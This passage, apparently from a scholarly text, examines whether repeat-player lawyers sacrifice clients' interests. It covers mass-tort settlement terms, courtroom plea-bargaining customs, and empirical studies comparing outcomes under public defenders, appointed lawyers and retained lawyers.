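Putting the cases before one judge reduces the risk of a reverse auction, since the defendant has fewer rival lawyers to play off against each other. But Burch argues in *Monopolies in Multidistrict Litigation* that the lead lawyers become monopolists within a proceeding, controlling the claims of people who did not choose them.

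Judges tend to choose lawyers with experience, money and a reputation for getting along with others. The judge who oversaw the Hurricane Katrina litigation wrote that being a team player was the main consideration. Another judge emailed colleagues a list of applicants and asked which of them not to appoint. Both approaches are understandable when dozens of lawyers have to work together, but they may exclude someone who would have objected to a bad settlement.

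Burch and Williams collected the names of the lead lawyers in 73 proceedings about defective products and misleading sales practices that were pending in May 2013. Together, the proceedings contained more than 312,500 lawsuits. Lawyers who held more than one leadership position in the sample filled 62.8 percent of the 1,221 positions on the plaintiffs' side, and 50 lawyers held 30 percent of those positions. One judge had appointed the same 62 lawyers to leadership positions in four proceedings about pelvic mesh implants. If those four count as one, repeat players' share falls to 54.9 percent.

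Individual defence lawyers were much less likely than plaintiffs' lawyers to appear more than once, but firms that appeared repeatedly filled 82.3 percent of the defence positions. Defendants usually choose their own lawyers, and a large firm can assign different partners to different cases.

Burch and Williams then drew a network in which each lawyer and each proceeding is a point, and a line joins each lawyer to every proceeding they helped lead. They ranked the points by how many connections they had, how often they lay on the shortest path between two others, and how close they were to other well-connected points. For example, a lawyer who helped lead one proceeding about hip implants and another about contraceptives might be the only link between two groups of lawyers, and would then score highly on the second measure.

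Nearly all the proceedings belonged to one dense network, and the same core group ranked highest on every measure. However, the network records official appointments, not friendships or favours. It also shows more about lawyers who worked together for plaintiffs than about how they treated their opponents, which Burch and Williams studied by examining the settlements.

### The terms of thirteen settlements

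Burch and Williams found 13 public settlements outside class actions, from 10 of the proceedings. Another 21 proceedings ended in confidential settlements. The table gives counts for some of the public settlements' terms that favoured the defendant or the lead lawyers.

| Term | Settlements, out of 13 | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant can withdraw if too few plaintiffs accept | 13 | Defendant |
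| Lead lawyers negotiated part of their pay with the defendant | 11 | Lead lawyers |
| Some of the money can return to the defendant | 4 | Defendant |
| People without a lawyer by a set date receive less | 3 | Defendant |

The earliest of these settlements, in 2004, concerned Propulsid, a heartburn drug made by a Johnson & Johnson company. Plaintiffs who joined gave up their lawsuits and submitted their claims to a panel of doctors. Only 32 of 4,245 qualified, and together they received about $3.7 million. The lead lawyers received $22.5 million because the court based their fee on the money in the settlement fund, not on what the plaintiffs were paid. Nobody objected to the fee. Johnson & Johnson got back $40 million.

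If most of the claims were weak, a loyal lawyer might not have won much more for these plaintiffs, but that would not justify the fee. A lawyer on an ordinary contingency fee earns little when clients recover little, so has reason to resist rules that disqualify nearly everyone. The Propulsid lawyers had much less reason to resist them because they had already negotiated their fee with Johnson & Johnson. They told the court that the settlement would become a template, and later settlements copied many of its terms.

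A defendant's right to withdraw can also give a plaintiff's own lawyer a reason to discourage holding out. In the settlement over the bone drug Fosamax, the manufacturer, Merck, could cancel the deal if a single plaintiff refused. A lawyer who earns one-third of each recovery might have 200 clients with offers of $100,000 each, and another with an offer of $150,000 for a claim worth $500,000. Persuading that client to refuse would eventually earn the lawyer about $117,000 more, but it would put $6.7 million in fees from the other clients at risk. Even a 2 percent chance that Merck would cancel would reduce the expected fees from those clients by $133,000, so the lawyer would lose money on average by giving the one client good advice.

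The settlements over Propulsid, Fosamax and the painkiller Vioxx went further, requiring lawyers to recommend the deal to all their clients and to stop representing anyone who refused. Plaintiffs who refused would then have to find another lawyer, and few might want the case. After some plaintiffs' lawyers complained that the Vioxx terms conflicted with ethical rules, the parties reinterpreted them to mean that a lawyer should recommend the settlement only if it was in the client's interest.

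High participation can also benefit plaintiffs. A company that wants to reassure its shareholders may pay extra to end nearly all the lawsuits at once, and Burch and Williams acknowledge that this money might not be available otherwise. A loyal lawyer could therefore agree to a participation threshold, but it is harder to explain why such a lawyer would agree to abandon clients who refuse the settlement.

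Higher pay for lead lawyers does not always cost the plaintiffs money either. In the Vioxx litigation, the judge had capped the common-benefit fee at 3 percent, and the lead lawyers used the settlement to raise it to 8 percent. The increase came out of the fees of the plaintiffs' individual lawyers, who protested. The judge eventually allowed 6.5 percent, or about $315 million. Plaintiffs could still lose indirectly if the lead lawyers gave the defendant something in exchange for the higher fee, but we can't tell from the settlement documents whether they did.

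Lawyers outside the leadership may be reluctant to object, because lead lawyers influence who gets work and how much it pays. In some proceedings, lead lawyers also sit on the committee that divides the common-benefit fee. A lawyer who protests in one case may find the same people making these decisions in the next. As in the repeated game, everyone can recognise a defector, remember the defection and retaliate, but here the lawyers who enforce cooperation are nominally on the defector's own side.

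Judges have less power over these settlements than over class settlements. Rule 23(e) does not apply, so the judge does not have to decide whether the terms are fair. The parties also rarely appeal. According to *The Rise of Repeat Players* (2019), lead lawyers on both sides can establish practices that favour themselves because there are few formal rules and their ethical duties are unclear.

Rule 16.1, which took effect in December 2025, is the first federal rule of civil procedure written for multidistrict litigation. It encourages judges to hold an early management conference and to ask the parties for their views on matters such as selecting and paying lead lawyers. This may help a judge notice conflicts of interest before those lawyers gain control. But the rule does not require the judge to approve a private settlement, so plaintiffs still depend mainly on their right to refuse one.

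### Are plaintiffs better off with experienced leaders?

*It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (2019) defends the use of repeat players in multidistrict litigation. It applies Galanter's argument about the advantages of experienced parties to the plaintiffs' lawyers, and concludes that the value these lawyers add for one-time plaintiffs is worth the risks.

Part of this value comes from sharing costs. If proving that a drug causes heart attacks takes $5 million of scientific work, no lawyer would do it for one claim worth $200,000. Spread over 5,000 claims, the work costs $1,000 per claim. Lead lawyers need enough money to pay for it years before a settlement, and enough experience to know which experts to hire.

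Experienced lawyers also know what defendants have paid in earlier cases, including some confidential ones, so a defendant can't easily mislead them about the usual price. Burch and Williams add that a defendant can infer that the claims are serious when certain firms join the litigation, because those firms investigate carefully before they sue. A drug company may therefore offer these lawyers more, whereas a settlement mill's reputation lowers the offers it gets.

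Neither side of this debate has good evidence about what plaintiffs would have received from other lawyers. Every proceeding that produced the thirteen settlements had at least one of the five best-connected plaintiffs' lawyers among its leaders, so there is no comparison group without them. Payment records are also often secret. Burch and Williams say they cannot tell whether repeat players get better or worse results for clients.

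It is plausible but unproven that repeat players in mass litigation settle against their clients' interests. The evidence about incentives is stronger than in ordinary lawsuits, because the lead lawyers wrote settlement terms that rewarded themselves and gave other lawyers a reason to push reluctant clients into accepting. Experienced lead lawyers might still have recovered more for the average plaintiff than newcomers would have. Plaintiffs with unusually strong claims are the most likely to have lost out, because they had the most to gain from refusing a standard offer and their own lawyers had good reason to talk them out of refusing.

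## Prosecutors and defenders observed at work

A prosecutor and a public defender can face each other every day, often before the same judge, while opposing lawyers in mass litigation may meet again only every few years. A public defender is a lawyer the government employs to represent people who cannot afford one. Researchers have watched prosecutors and defenders work together in courtrooms, corridors and offices since the 1960s. Most saw a good deal of cooperation, but they disagreed about whether it harmed defendants.

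Prosecutors and defenders cooperate mainly on plea bargaining, which *A Note on Plea Bargaining and Case Pressure* (Heumann, 1975) defines as a defendant giving up the right to a trial in exchange for a lower charge or sentence. A prosecutor might reduce a burglary charge to theft, or recommend eighteen months in prison instead of three years. According to an American Bar Association report covered by Connecticut Public (2023), 98 percent of federal criminal cases end this way, and trial rates are below 3 percent in states including Pennsylvania, Texas and New York.

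The man in the county jail can accept eighteen months for burglary or risk five years at trial. If he cares only about his expected time in prison, he should accept whenever his chance of conviction is above 30 percent, because 30 percent of sixty months is eighteen. His lawyer's advice to plead guilty may therefore be sound, but he still serves six extra months if a more persistent lawyer could have got him twelve. An observer who records a prosecutor's offers cannot see what the same prosecutor would have offered a different lawyer.

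### Normal crimes and going rates

The sociologist David Sudnow studied a public defender's office in California and described its routines in *Normal Crimes* (1965). A "normal crime" was a familiar type of case, with a typical offender, method and victim. In a normal burglary, an amateur without a weapon took cheap goods and did little damage. The public defender and the prosecutor both knew the type and its customary reduced charge, petty theft.

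Suppose the police catch a man leaving a closed shop at night with two cartons of cigarettes. The public defender visits him in jail and asks whether he had a weapon, whether he was alone, what he broke and what is on his record. His answers fit a normal burglary, so the defender proposes reducing the charge to petty theft and the prosecutor agrees. They may hardly discuss the evidence. The reduction has to be large enough to persuade the man to plead guilty, but small enough that the lawyers think he still gets the punishment he deserves. If he had carried a gun or wrecked the shop, the usual reduction would not apply and the lawyers would have to work out something else.

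Such customs also produce going rates for sentences. Merritt's *Courtroom Communities* (2022), a review for the research arm of the US Justice Department, explains that courts sort routine cases by offence, the defendant's record, aggravating or mitigating circumstances, and the strength of the evidence. Each court develops its own rates, so the same burglary might bring probation in one county and a year in jail in another.

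A going rate can protect defendants with weak lawyers. Mather (1979) argues in *Plea Bargaining Reexamined* that routinely giving the same reduction for the same facts has a common-sense fairness that is missing when the result depends on a lawyer's bargaining skill. As with settlement mills' standard prices, the main danger is to clients with unusual cases. If the defender asks only the questions needed to classify the burglary, the man may never get to explain that the shop's owner had told him to collect the cigarettes. That would be neglect, even if the defender did not intend to do the prosecutor a favour.

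### The defence lawyer as a "double agent"

Blumberg took a much darker view in *The Practice of Law as Confidence Game* (1967), arguing that defence lawyers were "double agents" who served the court while appearing to serve the client. He based the article on what he saw during many years of practice in the criminal courts of a large city, and did not claim methodological rigour.

The lawyers Blumberg called regulars handled most of the defendants who could pay. Many had once worked for the prosecutor. Each client soon left, but the regulars relied on police, jail staff and bondsmen, who post bail for a fee, for as long as they practised. Blumberg described courts with too many cases and too few staff, where everyone took shortcuts and so had a reason to keep quiet about everyone else's, but he did not think they were conspiring.

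The way clients paid also encouraged guilty pleas. A lawyer typically charged between $500 and $1,500 for a felony case that ended in a plea, and collected it in advance because a client in prison might not pay. A trial brought a larger fee, but most clients had little money, so a lawyer did best by finishing quickly. The simple model of effort predicts this kind of one-sided neglect, which doesn't require the prosecutor's help.

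Judges did help lawyers collect their fees, however. If a jailed client had not paid, the lawyer could ask for a delay, and the judge would agree, knowing that more time in jail would press the client to find the money. Judges also sat, looking almost bored, through passionate speeches that lawyers made largely to justify their fees. Afterwards the lawyer and the prosecutor would chat amiably. Blumberg believed that lawyers kept cases moving for the court in return. The delays come close to a side deal, since they helped the lawyer and kept the client in jail longer. But they were not well hidden. The lawyer gave the court an innocuous reason, yet Blumberg calls the tactic "not too subtle", so clients probably understood why they were waiting. He does not report how often it happened.

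### Who first suggested pleading guilty

Blumberg also had survey data from a random sample of 724 men who had pleaded guilty in one of the country's largest felony courts between 1962 and 1964. The men said who had first suggested a guilty plea and who had most influenced their final decision. The table leaves out some smaller groups.

| Person | First suggested a guilty plea | Had the most influence |
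|---|---|---|
| Defence lawyer | 407 | 411 |
| Fellow inmates | 119 | 14 |
| Prosecutor | 67 | 116 |
| Wife | 34 | 120 |
| Police | 14 | 4 |
| Judge | 4 | 26 |

In this sample, the defendant's own lawyer put the most pressure on him to plead guilty, and often enlisted his wife to help, though many people assumed that the police or prosecutors pressed hardest. About 46 percent of the men said that their lawyer suggested a guilty plea at the first meeting, and another 32 percent said that it happened at the second.

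The sample leaves out defendants who went to trial on a lawyer's advice, but there were few of them. Trials accounted for only about 3 percent of New York indictments in those years, according to figures Heumann takes from a book by Blumberg. The sample also leaves out defendants whose lawyers got the charges dismissed, and that omission could matter more.

The larger difficulty is that a loyal lawyer would often suggest a plea too, and the client's lawyer is the natural person to raise it. The early timing is more troubling, because a lawyer can't investigate much before a first meeting. But if the police caught the client with the stolen goods, there may have been little to investigate.

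After pleading guilty, 373 of the men told a probation officer that they were innocent, and only 95 admitted guilt. Blumberg did not assume these claims were true, since many of the men hoped that claiming innocence would help them at sentencing. He conceded in a footnote that guilty defendants often accept a reduced charge eagerly and that bargaining probably serves them fairly well. He worried more about innocent defendants, who face the same pressure to accept a deal.

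### The case for cooperation

Jerome Skolnick's *Social Control in the Adversary System*, also published in 1967, was more favourable to cooperation between opposing lawyers. Mather's *Some Determinants of the Method of Case Disposition* (1973) identifies Skolnick as one of the writers who suggested that a trial represents a failure to settle the case by bargaining. On that view, a defence lawyer who gets along with the prosecutor may be helping the client.

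The strength of that argument depends on how many defendants have a real defence. Mather reports that experienced defence lawyers in Connecticut and Los Angeles estimated that about 90 percent of their clients were guilty. If so, most clients have more to gain from a lower sentence than from a trial. She also cites Pamela Utz, who saw plea bargaining as a way for lawyers and judges to moderate excessively harsh criminal laws. But the 90 percent estimate comes from lawyers whose daily routine would be hard to justify if that estimate were wrong.

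Defence lawyers can also bargain more persistently than Blumberg's account suggests. *Trial by Plea Bargain* (1996), based on fieldwork with a group of court-appointed defence lawyers, found that they often negotiated several times for the same client, considering each time whether to settle or take the case further. A researcher who saw only the final friendly conversation would miss the offers the lawyers had already turned down.

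Even a lawyer who dislikes the prosecutor may have to recommend a plea because of the trial penalty, the harsher sentence that a defendant risks by going to trial. *Plea Bargaining's Uncertainty Problem* gives the example of Weldon Angelos, who turned down an offer of fifteen years on drug and gun charges and received fifty-five after a trial. A defence lawyers' association that Merritt cites says that people who go to trial receive sentences three times as long, on average, as they would have received by pleading guilty. That average is hard to verify because people who choose a trial may face different charges and evidence from those who plead guilty.

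Even a loyal representative may advise the client to go along with the custom, as with the going rate for estate agents' commissions. The defendant's loss would be visible only by comparison with a court that did not punish people for going to trial.

### The courtroom workgroup

In *Felony Justice* (1977), James Eisenstein and Herbert Jacob turned such observations into a theory of how criminal courts work. They gathered records on almost 1,500 cases in each of three cities, Baltimore, Chicago and Detroit, and observed each courtroom for about a week. They concluded that the dealings among members of a "courtroom workgroup" shape the outcome of cases. The workgroup consists of judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, along with clerks, bailiffs and, to a limited extent, defendants.

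As Merritt explains the theory, members of a workgroup share four goals: to reduce uncertainty about how cases will end, deal with cases quickly, stay on good terms and do justice. A guilty plea serves the first two directly. The prosecutor is sure of a conviction, the defence lawyer avoids preparing for a trial, and the judge can move on to the next case. The defendant may also value certainty, but has no reason to care whether the lawyers stay on good terms unless it affects the sentence.

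Stable membership should make cooperation easier. A prosecutor who has worked with the same defender for two years knows whether the defender's promise to produce a witness is reliable, while a newcomer may want that promise in writing. Lawyers who know each other are also more likely to meet again, which raises δ, the discount factor in the repeated game.

The three cities fit this idea less well than they first appear to. Baltimore's workgroups were much less stable than the others, and Heumann cites figures from the late 1960s showing that about 70 percent of felony cases there went to trial, compared with 20 percent in Chicago and 10 percent in Detroit. But in many Baltimore trials the judge decided the case by reading the transcript of an earlier hearing, without a contest before a jury. Mather has called this procedure a "slow plea of guilty".

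In a 1979 review of *Felony Justice*, Karl Schumann pointed out that the book never tests statistically whether more stable or cohesive groups produce more guilty pleas. The book shows that knowing the courtroom helps predict the result, but it identifies each courtroom by its judge. A lenient judge who attracts guilty pleas would therefore look the same in the data as a close-knit group.

Eisenstein and Jacob replied that they had never claimed the workgroup determines everything, and that the original charge, the defendant's characteristics and the strength of the evidence also mattered. They added that cooperation was low in Baltimore and "convictions flowed nonetheless". This weakens the suspicion that courts need defence lawyers' cooperation to convict people steadily.

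Later work treats workgroups as varying in closeness. Clynch and Neubauer (1994) reviewed earlier studies of trial courts and concluded that members of more cohesive groups are more likely to share attitudes and expectations. Cohesion alone doesn't show whether defendants are worse off, because shared expectations could help a group either give them fair discounts or discourage every challenge to the prosecution.

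### How new lawyers learn to bargain

Few lawyers start work at a criminal court planning to settle nearly every case. In *Plea Bargaining* (1978), Milton Heumann used interviews and observation to follow new prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges in three Connecticut cities. In a review of the book, Mather divides what newcomers learn into what they discover for themselves and what others teach them.

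New defence lawyers learn from experience that most of their clients appear to be guilty and that few cases raise a legal issue worth disputing. One Connecticut lawyer called the hopeless cases "born dead". They also learn that the main question is usually the sentence, so they begin to ask what a case is worth. A perfectly loyal lawyer would learn this too, and would probably take fewer cases to trial after a year than at the start.

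Prosecutors and judges taught the other lessons with rewards and punishments. They considered it unacceptable for a lawyer to file formal motions or insist on a trial for an obviously guilty client. If a lawyer did so, the client could expect a harsher sentence. The prosecutor might also refuse to negotiate with the lawyer or to share information, which was called "closing the files." These punishments are the clearest evidence in these studies of the kind of retaliation that sustains accommodation in the repeated game.

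Mather did fieldwork in Los Angeles in 1970 and 1971 and found that new lawyers learned much the same facts about their clients, but prosecutors there did not close their files to lawyers who filed motions. Defence lawyers often filed motions and did not think that doing so led to longer sentences. About 11.6 percent of felony cases in the Los Angeles superior court went to a full trial in 1970, compared with 3.8 percent in Connecticut's superior courts in 1972–73.

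The contrast suggests that plea bargaining need not involve retaliation, though other differences between the courts could explain the gap in trial rates. Judges appointed the public defenders in Connecticut, while Los Angeles hired its defenders through the civil service, which may have made those in Los Angeles more independent. California judges could not set the length of a state prison term, so a defendant who was going to prison anyway often had little to lose by asking for a trial. Office rules in Los Angeles also made it harder for prosecutors to drop weak cases.

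In Connecticut's lower courts, lawyers sometimes got deals by hustling and gamesmanship. But in the superior courts, which heard the most serious cases, Heumann found that being friendly with the prosecutor made no appreciable difference to the sentence and that the facts of the case mattered more. This impression came from interviews and observation, not from comparing sentences, but it is a reason not to assume that friendly lawyers are doing each other favours.

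### Courts with few cases and few trials

Heumann found in the records of Connecticut's superior courts that trials accounted for an average of only 8.7 percent of cases a year between 1880 and 1954. He was testing the view, held by many writers of the 1960s and 1970s, that plea bargaining existed because courts were overwhelmed and the system would collapse if every defendant demanded a trial.

He then compared the three quietest courts, which averaged 34, 56 and 73 cases a year, with the three busiest, which averaged 261, 278 and 332. After 1910 the two groups had very similar trial rates, and in some years the quiet courts tried a smaller share of their cases. He had no figures on how many judges and prosecutors each court employed, so a quiet court could still have been short of staff.

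A 1971 change in the law provided a better test by moving many less serious crimes to lower courts. The superior courts' annual caseload fell from 5,213 in 1970–71 to 3,004 in 1972–73, while the number of judges and prosecutors stayed the same. In Hartford, the busiest court, the caseload fell from 1,822 to 927. If its staff had held as many trials as before, the trial rate would have risen from 3.0 to 5.9 percent. It rose only to 3.2 percent, because the number of trials fell from 55 to 30. New Haven and Fairfield followed almost the same pattern.

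The cases that remained were more serious on average, and judges may have spent the time they saved on civil lawsuits. Still, if a lack of time had been the main obstacle to trials, there should have been at least some increase in them. Heumann thought a more likely explanation was that many defendants had little chance of acquittal and expected a lighter sentence for pleading guilty. In 88 public defender files, he found that the police had caught many of the clients red-handed.

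Caseload can affect how lawyers handle cases even if it doesn't explain everything they do. A busy prosecutor may drop marginal cases, offer larger reductions or demand heavier sentences after trial. A busy defender may miss a good defence, even if the share of clients who plead guilty stays the same. Heumann's figures count against the idea that reducing caseloads would bring back trials, but lighter caseloads could still get clients better deals.

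### One client's case and another's

A defender who negotiates with one prosecutor for forty clients could trade one client's interests for another's, much as an injury lawyer might with an insurance adjuster. The prosecutor might take six months off one client's robbery sentence if another client pleads guilty to burglary. Blumberg refers to a quid pro quo between opposing lawyers, but he does not describe them trading one client's interests for another's.

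Closing the files can have a similar effect even if the lawyers never discuss a trade. Suppose a motion to exclude evidence has a 20 percent chance of saving one client twenty-four months in prison, an average gain of 4.8 months. If the prosecutor retaliates by refusing to bargain in the lawyer's next ten cases, and each of those clients serves an extra month, the motion adds ten months to the other clients' prison time. A lawyer who wanted to minimise the clients' total time in prison would therefore not file it, even though loyalty to the first client calls for filing.

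The defender in this example is neither lazy nor selfish, and may believe that keeping the prosecutor's goodwill is best for clients, many of whom may benefit. But the first client did not agree to give up a motion to help ten strangers, and may never learn that the motion was possible. To detect the loss, a researcher would have to know how strong the motion was and what the lawyer expected the prosecutor to do in later cases.

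### Does the picture still hold?

Most of this fieldwork is about half a century old, but more recent research suggests that local habits still have a strong influence. Merritt, whose review draws on studies as recent as 2021, concludes that when legislators change sentencing laws, courts adapt the new rules to their existing customs. Prosecutors do much of this by deciding which eligible cases to charge under the new law.

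Connecticut's trial penalty also remains in dispute. A report announced in *New Report from Nation's Criminal Defense Bar Highlights Widespread Coercive Plea Bargaining* (2026) found that defendants across the state are losing their right to a trial because they risk much longer sentences if they go to trial. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, which announced the report, wrote it with the state's public defender office and another defence lawyers' group. All three have an interest in reducing the penalty. Their involvement shows that some defenders are publicly fighting the system, not just adapting to it.

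Recent evidence on how opposing lawyers treat each other is scarcer. Griffin and Caplow, in *Changes to the Culture of Adversarialness*, call relations between prosecutors and defence lawyers "infamously rocky" and describe distrust that hardens over time. This contrasts sharply with the friendly banter in Blumberg's courtroom, though courts probably differ. Lawyers who distrust each other can still settle nearly all their cases if the trial penalty is severe enough, so a high rate of guilty pleas is not evidence that they are on good terms.

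## Outcomes for clients of different kinds of defence lawyer

If regular dealings with prosecutors and judges led defence lawyers to sacrifice their clients, the lawyers who deal with them most should get the worst results. In the United States, these are usually public defenders. Defendants who cannot pay may instead get an appointed lawyer, a private practitioner whom the court assigns and pays case by case. Defendants who can pay may retain (hire) their own lawyer.

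Average sentences are a poor guide to how well each group of lawyers does, because their clients differ. The most useful studies therefore either examine courts where clients get lawyers almost at random or compare the same lawyer's results for different kinds of client.

### Familiar lawyers in a Florida court

Metcalfe (2016), in *The Role of Courtroom Workgroups in Felony Case Dispositions*, tried to measure familiarity itself. The theory of the courtroom workgroup implies that lawyers who know each other should settle more cases, and do so faster. Metcalfe tested this on 905 felony cases that began between 2002 and 2010, all from a public defender's office in one of Florida's larger counties. Of these, 408 went to trial and 497 ended in a plea of guilty or no contest.

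For each case, Metcalfe checked whether the prosecutor and the defender had already met in another case in the sample, and how many times. They had met before in 51 percent of the cases. Metcalfe did the same for the prosecutor and the judge, and for all three together. The table shows the results for the yes-or-no measure, adjusted for the seriousness of the charge, the defendant's record and other case features.

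| Who had met before | Odds of a plea | Time from arrest to outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor and defender | 55% lower | About 9% shorter |
| Prosecutor and judge | 56% higher | No clear difference |
| All three | 36% lower | No clear difference |

The odds of a plea are the number of pleas for each trial. About 1.25 percent of the office's felony cases went to trial, or one for every 79 pleas. If strangers went to trial at that rate, familiar pairs, with odds 55 percent lower, would have one trial for every 35 pleas and would still settle about 97 percent of their cases.

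Metcalfe also looked at how similar the three people were. When all three were the same sex, the odds of a plea were 72 percent higher and the case took about a fifth less time. Groups with larger gaps in experience were less likely to reach a plea. Sharing a law school or a race made no clear difference.

Metcalfe found that familiar prosecutors and defenders went to trial more often, which the theory did not predict. Metcalfe suggests that newcomers may go along with prosecutors to build goodwill, while established defenders feel less pressure to do so. But the sampling method could also have produced this result. Because trials are rare, Metcalfe included all of them but only about one plea in 65. Two lawyers who tried four cases together would appear together four times in the data, while two who resolved sixty cases by plea would appear together about once. Pairs that often went to trial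 would look familiar for that reason alone.

Metcalfe did not compare sentences, so we can't tell whether clients gained from the extra trials. *Courtroom Workgroups and Sentencing* (Haynes, Ruback and Cusick, 2010) examined sentences in Pennsylvania from 1990 to 2000. According to Metcalfe's summary, defendants were less likely to be incarcerated after sentencing in counties where more judges shared the district attorney's sex, age group or political party. Similarity between judges and prosecutors therefore doesn't always go with harsher treatment, but the study's measures of similarity left out defence lawyers.

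### Every fifth murder defendant in Philadelphia

Philadelphia's public defender's office, the Defender Association, began taking murder cases in April 1993. Since then, court staff have kept a log of murder defendants who cannot afford a lawyer and assigned every fifth one to the office. A judge picks a private lawyer for each of the others. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) used this rotation to compare 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005. The two groups had similar ages, criminal records and charges, which is consistent with effectively random assignment.

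Many defendants changed lawyers after being assigned one. Some found the money to hire their own, and the Defender Association had to give up some cases, such as those in which it had previously represented a witness. By the formal arraignment, a later hearing on the charges, only 59.2 percent of the defendants assigned to the Defender Association had a public defender, as did 15.5 percent of those originally meant for appointed lawyers. If the defendants who left the Defender Association had the most serious cases, comparing people by their final lawyer would overstate how well the public defenders did.

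Anderson and Heaton therefore compared people by their original assignment, whoever ended up representing them, and then scaled up the difference:

effect of a public defender = difference in results between the assigned groups ÷ difference in the share who had a public defender

For example, 26.2 percent of defendants assigned to appointed lawyers got life sentences, compared with 19.5 percent of those assigned to the public defender, a difference of 6.7 percentage points. The share who actually had a public defender differed by 43.7 points between the two groups, so the estimated effect is 6.7 ÷ 0.437, or about 15 points. The table gives the estimates after further adjustment for the defendants' characteristics, records and charges. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5 percent significance level.

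| Outcome | Average for those assigned to appointed lawyers | Effect of a public defender | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | −3.7 points | −5% |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | −11.0 points* | −19% |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | −16.1 points* | −62% |
| Expected time served | 11.0 years | −2.6 years* | −24% |
| Pleaded guilty | 28.1% | +21.3 points* | +76% |

The evidence on life sentences is the strongest. The drop in murder convictions is barely statistically significant, and would not be significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Death sentences were too rare for a useful comparison.

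In 89 cases, one of two co-defendants had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. Juries or judges acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients on every charge, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients.

Anderson and Heaton also tried the usual method of earlier studies, which adjusts for recorded differences between clients but ignores the random assignment. With this method they found a drop of less than 5 points in life sentences and no drop in murder convictions. Some older studies that found little difference between types of lawyer may therefore have missed a real one.

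Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty far more often than appointed lawyers' clients but spent less time in prison, which suggests that a guilty plea is not a reliable sign that a lawyer has betrayed a client. Anderson and Heaton think the defenders persuaded clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which spared them murder convictions and life sentences. Appointed lawyers took more cases to trial, but their clients were about as likely to be convicted of some charge.

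### Flat fees and judges' favour

To find out why the results differed so much, Anderson and Heaton interviewed three judges, four current or recent public defenders and thirteen lawyers who took appointments. Anderson had worked for the Defender Association from 1996 to 2004, which is a reason for some caution about the interviews, but he had no control over which lawyer each defendant got.

Pay was one likely cause. An appointed lawyer received $1,333 for preparing a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, however long the preparation took. After the first half-day of trial, each full day in court paid another $400, so five such days paid as much as all the preparation for the trial. In the simple model of effort, the lawyer's share of the gain from further preparation was zero. The low fees also kept many good lawyers from taking appointments, and the lawyers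 who did take them often accepted more cases than they could prepare properly.

Persuading a young client to accept a plea can take many visits. Public defenders, who were on salary, made these visits, and some appointed lawyers criticised them for it. One appointed lawyer told Anderson and Heaton that time with the client was "highly overrated". Each public defender client had two lawyers, plus investigators and other specialists as needed. The public defenders' office had some money of its own for expert witnesses, whereas an appointed lawyer had to ask a judge for funding.

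Appointed lawyers also relied on judges for future work. Judges with crowded calendars had reason to choose lawyers who filed few motions and called few witnesses, which gave lawyers who wanted more appointments a reason to limit both. At least one appointed lawyer denied that this affected the defence. Judges had also used appointments to reward political supporters, though most interviewees thought this had become much less common.

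This dependence is different from familiarity, since appointed lawyers could be repeat players too. In the early 1990s the journalist Fredric Tulsky found one who had represented 62 homicide defendants in two years. The Philadelphia study therefore partly compares two groups of insiders, of whom only the appointed lawyers depended on a judge for their next case. Kamali, interviewed by the American Economic Association about how courts should assign lawyers to poor defendants, considers it most important to remove conflicts of interest between defendants and whoever selects and pays their lawyers.

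### Co-defendants in San Francisco

Flat fees are a less likely explanation in San Francisco, where state bar guidelines call for appointed lawyers to earn at least as much per hour, after office costs, as comparable public defenders. *Make or Buy?* (Shem-Tov, 2022) compared people arrested there over the same incident. The public defender's office usually represents only one co-defendant and leaves the rest to appointed lawyers, because one co-defendant may want to blame another.

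Comparing co-defendants holds constant the incident and the police work, and nearly always the judge. However, the office's lawyer chose which defendant to represent, after having about an hour to read the police reports and talk to the defendants. The head of the office said it tried to take the person in the worst position, while representatives of the local bar association suspected that it took cases that were easier to win. Shem-Tov found no sign of either practice in the defendants' charges, records, age or race.

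Among 7,164 defendants in cases involving both public defenders and court-appointed attorneys, public defenders' clients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be convicted, a relative drop of 6.4 percent. They were 1.8 percentage points less likely to go to prison, a relative drop of 22 percent, and their prison terms were about 10 percent shorter. Among all defendants with either kind of lawyer, the difference in prison terms was about 33 percent, but much of that gap is probably due to public defenders having easier cases. The benefit of having a public defender was larger in serious cases and for people with longer records, according to a policy brief, *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?* (Shem-Tov, 2018).

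One co-defendant's lawyer can affect the other's sentence. Shem-Tov points out that a public defender who gets unlawfully obtained evidence thrown out may help everyone in the case, in which case comparing co-defendants would understate the benefit of having a public defender. But if a public defender got a client a lighter sentence for testifying against the co-defendant, the difference between their sentences would exaggerate how much public defenders help defendants overall.

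A typical public defender client's first lawyer had started 236 cases in the data, compared with 55 for the lawyer of a typical client with appointed counsel. But the appointed lawyers had practised for a median of about 22 years, compared with 6 for the public defenders, and may have known many of the prosecutors from earlier years. Shem-Tov did not measure how often particular defenders and prosecutors met.

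Public defenders had also attended higher-ranked law schools on average. When Shem-Tov adjusted for such differences between the lawyers, most of the gap in convictions disappeared but the gap in prison terms barely changed. The adjusted estimates are too imprecise to show how much of the public defenders' advantage came from the lawyers themselves and how much from their office.

### The same Texas lawyers with different clients

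Defendants with appointed lawyers are more likely to be convicted and jailed than those who hire their own. Weaker lawyers may take the appointed work (adverse selection), or the same lawyers may try less hard for appointed clients (a form of moral hazard). Many private lawyers take both appointed and paying clients, so researchers can compare how the same lawyer does for each. *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?* (Agan, Freedman and Owens, 2021) does this with court records from one large jurisdiction in Texas.

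Agan and colleagues found that the gap between appointed and retained lawyers' results came mainly from differences between the cases and from the same lawyers doing worse when appointed than when retained. They concluded that moral hazard was a more likely explanation than the tendency of weaker lawyers to take appointments, which contributed less to the gap.

Comparing how the same lawyer's clients fare depending on who pays removes differences in schooling and general ability. It also removes most differences in familiarity with the court, because the lawyer knows the same judges and prosecutors whoever is paying. If that familiarity made the lawyer equally disloyal to all clients, both kinds of client would have worse outcomes, and the comparison would show no gap between them.

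However, a lawyer might trade away an appointed client's interests to benefit a paying client, which would produce the same gap in outcomes as working less hard for appointed clients. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether the gap is larger when the same prosecutor handles both cases.

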